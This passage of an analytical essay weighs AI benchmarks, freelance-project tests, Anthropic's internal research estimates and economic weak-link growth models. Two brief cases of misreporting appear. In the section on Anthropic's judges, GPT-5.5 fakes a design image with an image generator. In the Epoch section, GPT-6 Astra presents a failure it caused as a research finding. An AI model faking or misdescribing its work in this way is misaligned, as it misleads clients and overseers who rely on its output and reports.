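Even at 88%, someone who handed over 20 tasks a week would get two or three unusable answers and would have to check all 20 to find them. The top of the range may be unreachable on this measure. If raters wrongly rejected one good answer in ten, even a perfect model would score only 90%.

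Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow down. That seems too confident, since progress could also speed up, especially if AI does more of the research, and the newest model they studied dates from August 2025. The projection is better understood as what would happen if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

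### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI directly with human work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs, together with the finished work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy and include writing legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

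The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was as good as the expert's or better. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. As in the MIT study, models did better on shorter tasks.

The strongest models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* lists rental clerks, inventory clerks, sales managers and software developers among the occupations where models did best. Software developers may rank higher here than in the MIT study because the models could use tools and produce files. But the results come from only five tasks per occupation, so one unusual task could move an occupation far up or down the list.

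GDPval's standard, matching or beating an expert's work, is much stricter than "minimally sufficient". GPT-5 met it in 38.8% of comparisons. When other professionals reviewed the work that had lost, they called only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, which implies that roughly 82% of all GPT-5's work was fit for use. GPT-5 was therefore quite reliable at producing usable work while still far below the experts, so AI could meet the two standards years apart.

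Scores have since risen quickly. GPT-4o, from spring 2024, scored 12.4%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In log-odds, scores rose by about 1.2 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5, then by 2.2 in about eight and a half months, or roughly 3 a year, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The leading models in the MIT study gained only 0.41 a year.

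Some of the difference comes from the scoring. If an AI's work is usually slightly worse than an expert's, a small improvement can reverse many verdicts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat formatting also sways the graders, since models did worse on plain text than on slides and spreadsheets. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its formatting and follow instructions more carefully, together with a few technical changes, improved its results by several points. Developers can also train models for the test. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that this raised the score of an experimental version of GPT-5.

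These explanations probably don't account for a rise from 39% to 85%. GDPval suggests that progress on professional work after mid-2025 was broad and faster than the MIT trend. If every occupation counts equally, an average of 84.9% requires at least 31 of the 44 occupations to be above 50%. This breadth is some evidence for the "together" half of the table, while the speed makes "gradual" less certain.

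But performance on professional work doesn't improve with every new model. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means graders would prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time. Yet Astra raised the score on a test of command-line work from 40% to 59%. Astra took about half as many steps as Sol on the GDPval tasks, so its lower rating may reflect less work on each task rather than less ability.

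Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP or from O*NET. Their test, GDPx, covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. That is sensible for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but the test is less useful for judging whether most domains reach human level together, because it leaves out government and real estate.

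GDPval shares some of the MIT study's limits. Each task comes with full instructions, and the model has one chance to complete it. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context. The test also excludes tasks that depend on a company's own software or on conversations with other people.

The time spent checking also limits the gains. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and someone had to redo the tasks where it fell short. With those steps included, using GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times faster. If GPT-5.5 is as fast as GPT-5 and its work takes as long to review, its score of 84.9% would make the work about 2.3 times faster.

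## Tests on whole projects and whole jobs

The worker ratings and GDPval both measure performance on one task at a time. Clients usually want a whole project, and one bad part can ruin it. A model that gets each part of a ten-part project right 95% of the time would get the whole project right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), if the failures are independent and nobody repairs them.

The 60% figure depends on both conditions. If the model fixes half of its failures, it completes 78% of projects. If the failures all occur in the same few projects, it completes 95%.

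Uneven skills lower the completion rate even more. Suppose a model gets nine of a project's ten parts right 99% of the time but the tenth only 10% of the time. It gets 90% of the parts right on average, yet it completes only 9% of projects. Perfecting the nine strong parts would raise the completion rate only to 10%, while getting the weak part right 99% of the time would raise it to 90%. So AI can score close to full automation on single tasks while finishing almost no projects, and a single improvement can then quickly raise the share it finishes.

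### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 real freelance projects. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video and data analysis. One client wanted five short animations of a pair of earbuds with replaceable batteries, and another wanted a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The professionals who did the projects took a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

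The AI gets the client's brief and files, and reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most reviewers think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and that it is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on six projects, or 2.5%, and GPT-5 met it on four.

The reviewers agreed with each other 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two reviewers who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree just as often. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every success, and they also checked a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrongly rejected work.

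Many of the failures were basic. Reviewers found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions, missing or unfinished work in 36% and corrupted or empty files in 18%. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The score is low partly because of how Mazeika and colleagues chose the projects. They left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs. They also left out tutoring, teamwork and anything else that requires talking to the client, which may be harder for AI. So the automation rate is useful for tracking progress, but not as an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do.

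GPT-5 did far better on GDPval, scoring 38.8%. The greater length of the freelance projects seems to explain almost all of the difference. They took people about 4.3 times as long as GDPval's tasks. If you treat each project as 4.3 such tasks in a row, GPT-5 should complete 0.388 to the power 4.3, or 1.7%, which matches its actual score on the projects.

But this is a coincidence. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, found that AI's success rate does not fall on projects that take people longer, and may rise slightly. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly but AI still can't, while current models finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. The project with one weak part is therefore a better model of this work than the project with ten equal parts. For the same reason, researchers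 can't sensibly calculate a time horizon from these projects the way METR does for software.

The Center gives examples from different fields but no automation rates by field. Such rates would be imprecise anyway, because each field has only about ten projects on average, so a single project would change the rate by about ten percentage points. In 2025, agents succeeded mostly in audio editing, images for advertisements and logos, report writing, and code for interactive charts. They often failed in architecture, game development and web development, where they had to look at their work or try it out to find the mistakes.

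### How much of the gain came from the model?

In the July update, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Fable 5's score was the highest of the 15 agents on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in late July. With only 240 projects, chance alone could move that score by about five points either way. The Center for AI Safety had first announced 16.1% for Fable 5, the figure given in its newsletter, *AISN #76*. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%.

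The models weren't the only thing that changed between the two rounds.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best automation rate | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Time limit | One hour by default for agents using Scale AI's desktop software | 24 hours |
| Tools | Basic tools for files, images, speech and video | Over 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when needed |
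| Checking | Mostly left to the agent doing the work | A second agent reviews the work and sends it back for changes |

The higher spending limit probably did little by itself, because the agents in 2025 spent only $2.34 per project on average. The second agent may matter more, because the Center found that agents are too optimistic about their own work and that a separate critic lets them turn extra spending into better results. In the ten-part example, catching and fixing half the failures this way would raise completion from 60% to 78%.

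Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same agent software, so the 7.5-point difference between them, more than half of the total rise of 13.3 points, came from the model, Fable 5's larger budget, or both. The model probably accounts for most of the difference, because Fable 5 costs more per token and some of its budget only covered that higher price.

The earlier part of the rise, from 2.5% to 8.3%, is harder to divide between better models and a better setup. GPT-5 scored 1.7% with one agent program and 0.8% with another, which suggests that better software can help a lot, though the difference is only two projects. Running one of the 2025 models in the 2026 setup would show how much the setup contributed, but the Center's results don't include this test. A client may not care whether the model or the setup improved, but gains from a critic and a longer time limit are not evidence that broader pretraining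 improves many kinds of work together.

A higher automation rate also doesn't guarantee that AI is cheaper. If Fable 5 used the full $150 limit on every project and completed 15.8% of them, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a professional. Most attempts should cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results.

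### Epoch AI's own work

Freelance projects come with a complete brief. Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff to see how AI handles a job in which it has to find some of the context itself. In an earlier Epoch AI trial, AI failed all three of the real tasks that the researcher Anson Ho had chosen to be difficult for it, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

The October 2026 test was larger, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models got about the same context as a new employee, including a workspace and a Google account. Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

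In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers scored AI models' work against a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

An average of 65% doesn't show how many tasks Epoch could hand over. Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on all 11 tasks. A worker who did seven of them perfectly and the other four not at all would average 64%, and Epoch could hand over those seven.

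Hong and colleagues think the models may have met mostly the easier rubric items. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that needs judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra could suggest promising research questions, but in a pilot experiment it set the tested models' output limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and Astra reported this as an important finding about the models. In the design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

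These mistakes are hard to fix by checking a few details, because the reader has to know that the finding is wrong or the chart is confusing. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge even when the model's work meets most of the rubric.

As with the ten-step tasks in the scaling studies, most of the progress in finished work may come only after a model is quite good at the individual items. Employers could then start handing over a task fairly suddenly, but this would happen at different times for different tasks.

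Epoch has already removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes the test look harder than the whole job, much as leaving out content writing did for the freelance projects.

None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general capabilities index. This is good evidence that a high general score does not mean a model can do a whole job. But the test covers one small research organisation, and its tasks are a poor guide to work such as bookkeeping.

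### Research inside Anthropic

AI companies can study their own staff's work on a much larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a serious weakness.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human reviewers' 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human reviewers, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models well but exaggerated the newer models' improvement over the older ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, which a judge could discover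 only by opening the 3D model.

Anthropic's raters may not make the same mistake, because deciding who led a piece of research differs from deciding whether a floor plan is good enough. But if they overrated newer models, the error would inflate both the August figure and the growth from February to August.

AI's share of the work can also grow without AI replacing anyone. Suppose people complete 100 pieces of research, and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude's share is then 35 out of 135, or 26%, although people do as much as before. The extra research would still be valuable, but Claude would not have automated a quarter of the staff's existing work.

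Leading the work is at least a stricter standard than contributing to it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. So Claude was writing most of the code while leading only about a quarter of the work as a whole.

Anthropic also thought that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This fits the 26% figure, because if the work Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to lead half the work under those assumptions, or speed up the work that people lead. In November, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators thought the company's pace had doubled.

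An earlier measure rose more slowly. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists of many such decisions, so a modest improvement in each could greatly increase the number of projects a model can lead.

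Outsiders can check this kind of progress only roughly. Epoch AI has listed more than 60 tasks in AI research, in six categories, and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Because the list is fixed, new work created by AI doesn't add to the total. But the ratings are Epoch's own judgment, and it warns that it may have missed some tasks.

### Improving together, years apart

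Percentages that start near zero can multiply quickly, so log-odds give a fairer comparison. On the freelance projects, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is a gain of about 2 in log-odds over eight and a half months, or 2.8 a year. GDPval scores rose by roughly 3 a year on the same scale from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. AI was improving at about the same speed on both tests, although its scores were much higher on GDPval.

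GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the freelance projects, a gap of 4.4 in log-odds. If project scores rose by 2.8 a year, AI would take about a year and a half to do as well on the projects as GPT-5.5 did on GDPval. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 alone, project scores rose by 1.9 a year, and at that rate it would take over two years. It could take longer if part of the gain came from a one-time improvement in the setup.

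Both tests compare AI with professionals on computer work, yet AI seems to reach professional level on them about two years apart. This is some evidence against a very narrow version of the simultaneity claim. The gap could be wider among the freelance projects, since AI already handles some audio and advertising work but struggles with buildings and games.

Anthropic's figures suggest much faster change within a single field. Claude's share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, a gain of 3.5 in log-odds. Another gain of that size would bring it to 92%, though two estimates that depend on the company's own models are far too little evidence to forecast one. If it did happen, AI research would be almost fully automated while AI was still failing at many design projects, as in the "staggered and sudden" history in which AI research is automated first.

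How close AI seems to human level also depends on whether you count tasks or jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. The model failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee, but both judgments can be right because one weak skill can be enough to fail a whole job. Mollick's definition also leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

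## Economic models: what the last unautomated tasks do to output

When AI takes over the computer work in a job, a person still has to do the rest, which limits how fast the job gets done. Economists have modeled how this limit affects the output of a whole economy. Their models help in judging whether the transition would be abrupt, because AI's abilities could improve suddenly while output rises gradually, or the reverse.

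### A bakery with free bread

Suppose a bakery delivers all its bread. If a machine could bake unlimited loaves for free, the bakery could still sell only as many as its drivers delivered. Delivery would be a weak link, a task that limits total output because other tasks can't easily substitute for it. Vans can substitute for bicycles, however, so if vans became free, a shortage of cyclists would no longer limit deliveries.

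The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If baking becomes 1% cheaper relative to delivery, a bakery with an elasticity of 0.5 raises its ratio of baking to delivery by about 0.5%, so baking's share of its costs falls. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio rises by about 2%, and baking's share rises.

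Economists often combine many tasks in a constant-elasticity production function. If all tasks are equally important, output is

Y = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Here xᵢ is the amount of task *i* that people and machines do, and ε is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/xᵢ)

The average speed of a journey follows the same rule. If you drive two 60-kilometre stretches at 60 km/h, the trip takes two hours. If you could cross the first stretch instantly, the trip would still take an hour, so your average speed would only double.

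### Making tasks free

Suppose every task starts with the same number of workers, and that number and total output are both set to 1. AI then takes over a share *b* of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them at no cost, so 1/x is zero for those tasks.

If the displaced workers don't take up other tasks, 1/x is still 1 for each remaining task. Those tasks make up 1 − *b* of the total, so the average of 1/x is 1 − *b* and output is 1/(1 − *b*).

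If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − *b*) times as many workers as before, so its 1/*x* falls to 1 − *b*. The average of 1/*x* across all tasks is then (1 − *b*) × (1 − *b*), so output is 1/(1 − *b*)².

At other elasticities below one, the exponent on 1/(1 − *b*) is ε/(1 − ε) if workers stay and 1/(1 − ε) if they move. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

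| Share of tasks AI takes over | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Elasticity 0.5, workers move | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Elasticity 0.3, workers move | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |

These are extreme cases. The larger figures hold only if a displaced translator is as good at nursing as a nurse. In every row, land, energy and buildings never run short, and AI's output is unlimited and free.

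The results depend most on the assumption of unlimited free output. Suppose AI instead does ten times as much of each task as people used to do. At an elasticity of 0.5, if workers move to the remaining tasks, output reaches 10 times its starting level when AI has taken over 90% of tasks. Automating the rest raises it only to 11 times, because the workers freed from those tasks can add only a little to what the machines produce. The huge gains at the end of the table therefore require a huge supply of machine work as well as the automation of the last tasks.

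Switching a task from people to machines may also bring no immediate gain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that if a machine gets cheaper gradually, firms adopt it when it costs the same as a worker, so they save nothing at that moment. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than people do. AI could be an exception, since GPT-5 was far faster than GDPval's experts while most of its work was still worse than theirs. If a model is cheap long before it is good enough, output can jump once it is.

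### A ceiling, then a steep finish

If 10% of tasks still need people, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers stay in their original tasks, output can't rise above ten times its starting level, however good AI becomes at the other 90%. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the remaining tasks. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks raises the limit on output another tenfold, or a hundredfold if displaced workers move to the tasks that still need people.

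Growth therefore depends on what fraction of the *remaining* tasks AI takes over each year, even when automation proceeds smoothly. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining tasks every year and workers move to the tasks that are left, output grows by 23% every year. If AI instead takes over a tenth of the original tasks every year, output grows by 23% in the first year, 44% in the fifth, 300% in the ninth, and without limit in the tenth.

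The spread of crossing points has a similar effect. In the bell-curve model, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI's share of tasks rises from 50% to 98% in one year with the narrow spread (*s* = 0.5). Over that year, output rises 22-fold if workers stay, or nearly 500-fold if they move. With the wide spread (*s* = 2), the share rises from 50% to 69%, and output rises 1.6-fold if workers stay or 2.6-fold if they move.

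Output can rise much more steeply if AI reaches human level in many domains at about the same time, but only if the last few tasks are automated then too. If 5% of tasks took 20 years longer to automate than the rest, output would level off at 20 times its starting level, or 400 times if workers moved into those tasks, until AI began to take them over as well.

Whether such a rise counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend you compare it with. At ordinary growth of 3% a year, output rises 34% in ten years. In the earlier example of a release every six months, if every firm adopts each model immediately and displaced workers don't move to other work, the release centred on the midpoint multiplies output by 2.2 with the narrow spread. That equals about 27 years of ordinary growth. With the wide spread, it raises output by 22%, or nearly seven years of growth.

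But with the narrow spread, the previous release would already have raised output by 35%. Measured against that growth rate, the next release puts output less than a year ahead of trend. Automating many tasks at nearly the same time can therefore produce a discontinuity relative to ordinary growth, even if each release looks like a continuation of the last. Slow adoption would make output rise more smoothly.

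### When tasks substitute easily

Unautomated tasks limit output much less when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is higher. In this table, AI does 100 times as much of each task it takes over as people did, and workers don't move to other tasks.

| Share of tasks AI takes over | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |
| Elasticity 1 | 1.6 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
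| Elasticity 2 | 3.6 | 30 | 83 | 100 |

At an elasticity of 2, output is already 83 times its starting level when a tenth of tasks still need people, so the last tasks add little. If AI's output were unlimited, automating a single task would make total output infinite at any elasticity of one or more. Jones and Tonetti think this shows why an elasticity below one is more natural.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of substitution between capital and labour find elasticities below one, including an average of 0.3 in one review and values from 0.4 to 0.7 in recent papers. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for substitution between tasks, because firms also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

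A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet information technology's share of US business income has fallen from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

The predicted rise in output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI takes over 99% of tasks and the displaced workers move to the remaining 1%, output rises about 100,000-fold at an elasticity of 0.6, which is roughly the value *GATE* uses, and about 720-fold at 0.3. These estimates of the elasticity all come from economies in which people did most of the intellectual work, so they may be poor guides to an economy in which machines do it.

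### A slow explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), suggested that AI may be the next phase of a process of automation that already includes steam engines, electricity and autopilots. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, the 2017 model sets the path of automation in advance and keeps the productivity of people and machines at each task constant. Its main result is that weak links may restrain growth, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The result doesn't predict when this would happen.

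In Jones and Tonetti's own model, automation speeds itself up because new ideas lead to better machines and the extra output funds more research. Machines first take over the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage over people. For the historical estimates, Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks tend to have high labour costs, since work that is hard for people is often easy for machines.

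They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Most of the historical gain therefore came from removing weak links by automating more tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that output would rise by just under a fifth if AI made a third of the economy, roughly half of what workers earn, unlimited and free. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a related essay by Charles Jones, gives a gain of 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which the essay counts as half of all inputs. The two gains are similar because the second matches a lower elasticity of 0.2, which offsets the larger share.

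Neither calculation includes displaced workers moving into other jobs. If the displaced half of the workforce took up the same work as the other half and did it equally well, the gain in Jones and Tonetti's example would be about 48%. That would still be a modest gain from an AI that could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work.

In their simulations over time, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In newer simulations from *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given in May, Jones (2026) finds that growth in the faster scenario reaches 13%. He says growth could explode, "but slowly".

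Early growth could be a poor guide to later growth. Jones and Tonetti compare three scenarios: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower version, growth is almost the same in all three for about 75 years, but it eventually explodes in the first and falls to a low rate in the second.

The paper's main weakness is its measure of automation, which comes from asking ChatGPT to list important tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. The paper calls this measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. In the baseline for US private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

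The fast version may also be too slow for AI. It starts with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. The comparisons with human performance suggested that AI could go from being able to do 20% of computer work to 99% in a little over five years. At that rate, it would learn to do more than half of the remaining tasks each year. Those estimates leave out physical work and delays in adoption, but the gap between the two rates is so large that it probably explains more of the disagreement over growth than the elasticity does.

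The last tasks can take a long time to automate even if AI learns from its own use. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), automated work produces data that helps automate more tasks, but people's share of tasks falls only as a power of time. For example, if that share were 1 divided by the number of years, it would reach 10% after ten years and 1% only after a hundred. The model can still produce explosive growth as capital builds up, though wages stagnate.

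### GATE's much faster growth

In GATE, AI automates tasks in order of complexity. The share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from 10% at the start to 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. With the default settings, this rise spans about six orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15% of all tasks. Narrowing this range makes automation more abrupt.

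If the share of tasks automated rises in a straight line with compute, the last tenth of tasks needs no more extra compute than any earlier tenth, so each equal increase in compute automates a larger fraction of the tasks that remain. This assumption favours a steep finish even before the model includes any economics.

*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast discussion, reports that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in GATE's default scenario. A table in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists GATE at 30%, alongside estimates of 0.25% to 0.6% from the OECD and 0.29% from the European Central Bank.

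Much of the difference comes from investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project is 2% of that $25 trillion. GATE's standard version sets investment at the level a single planner would choose if they knew in advance how automation would go and wanted to maximise everyone's long-run consumption. The 2027 figure is therefore better understood as what might follow from enormous investment than as a forecast. Optional settings that add uncertainty or make research less rewarding reduce investment.

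Other defaults in GATE also favour fast growth. Workers can move to any remaining task, and natural resources don't limit output. But the model leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which could make its estimates too low.

In an example from GATE, output rises 2.25-fold, or (3/2)², when a third of labour tasks can be done in unlimited amounts and the elasticity is two thirds. The example treats labour as the only input. GATE's full formula also includes buildings and equipment, and with the default settings output would rise only about 1.7-fold until investment caught up.

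### Weak links inside one job

The same problem arises within a single job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* notes that nobody wants a cook who follows only most of a recipe. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a product's quality as the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others.

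Suppose a worker divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. If the value of the output is the four qualities multiplied together, it is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does one task at the same quality, the worker can spend 2 hours 40 minutes on each of the other three, and the value rises to about 38.

If the machine is free and equally good at all four tasks, it is worth using for the first task once its quality reaches 0.84, less than half the worker's original standard. But its quality has to reach 8, four times the original standard, before it is worth using for the last task, because by then the worker spends the whole day on that task. So even if AI reached human level at all four tasks at once, employers would still automate them at different times.

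Gans and Goldfarb find, however, that a workplace can change suddenly even while machines improve smoothly, because firms may need to automate several tasks together. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Adding up the tasks AI can do will therefore overestimate job losses when tasks depend on each other.

### Ways around the bottleneck

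One reply to these models is that firms will redesign work around whatever AI can't do. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. In their model, AI can do several adjacent steps without a human stepping in between them, and firms choose how to divide the steps into jobs.

Suppose writing a report takes five steps, each of which takes a person an hour, and a person must spend half an hour checking each unbroken run of steps done by AI. If AI can do everything except the third step, the report needs two hours of human time, because the third step takes an hour and the runs before and after it each take half an hour to check. If the firm can move the third step to the end, only one run needs checking and the total falls to an hour and a half. Automating the third step would save more, reducing the total to half an hour.

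Some evidence also suggests that redesign has limits. GATE's elasticity comes from long-run estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, which should reflect at least some of the ways firms reorganised around earlier machines. AI may allow more reorganisation than those machines did, but nobody can yet measure how much.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a 2026 essay, predicts that AI and robots will beat human productivity by about 2030 at every task that growth requires. The author argues that the elasticity would then stop mattering, because human labour would no longer be the weak link, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The author also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

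This disagreement is about how soon the last tasks will be automated, which can't be determined from the formula. The author agrees that other weak links, such as energy, would remain, but makes a good point about which tasks growth requires. A kindergarten that still needs teachers doesn't stop automated factories from building more chips and robots. Those industries could grow very quickly even while childcare limited how much better off families became.

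AI research may have especially few lagging tasks, since most of it happens on computers. Suppose 5% of research can't go faster because experiments must wait for scarce chips, and everything else becomes unlimited. Displaced researchers can't do a chip's work, so the formula for workers who stay applies. Research would go 20 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.6 times faster at 0.3. Weak links would keep the speedup finite, but even 3.6 times would be a major acceleration. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones that suggests such bottlenecks could limit growth even when AI automates research and development.

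Large gains in research speed could still take years to raise output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the two groups' disagreement to how seriously each takes production bottlenecks. It notes that in the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, output is only 4% higher by 2040.

AI may cause harm before it can do the last tasks. In a paper with the same title as the May talk, Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to stop a whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system, even if most other work still needed people.

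## Records of use, employment and physical work

Firms have adopted AI gradually and at very different rates in different industries, whereas several of the calculations about output assume that firms use AI as soon as it can do a task. Employment has also changed much less than AI's test scores have.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The best official U.S. figures come from a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The share of businesses that did stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 it was about a quarter, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

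A longer graph of this survey shows a jump in late 2025, mostly because the Bureau changed the question. Until November 2025 the question covered AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. The Bureau then widened it to "any of its business functions", and about 18% said yes. TechInformed notes that the change was large enough to need a new time series. Under the old question, the share had risen from a little under 6% in a year, an increase that the Federal Reserve (2026) puts at 3.9 percentage points.

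Firms' uptake of AI rose from 18% to 25% during 2026, a gain of about 0.4 in log-odds. AI's success rate on freelance projects rose by about 2.8 a year on the same scale. The two measures count different things, but firms are clearly taking up AI more slowly than it is improving on the projects.

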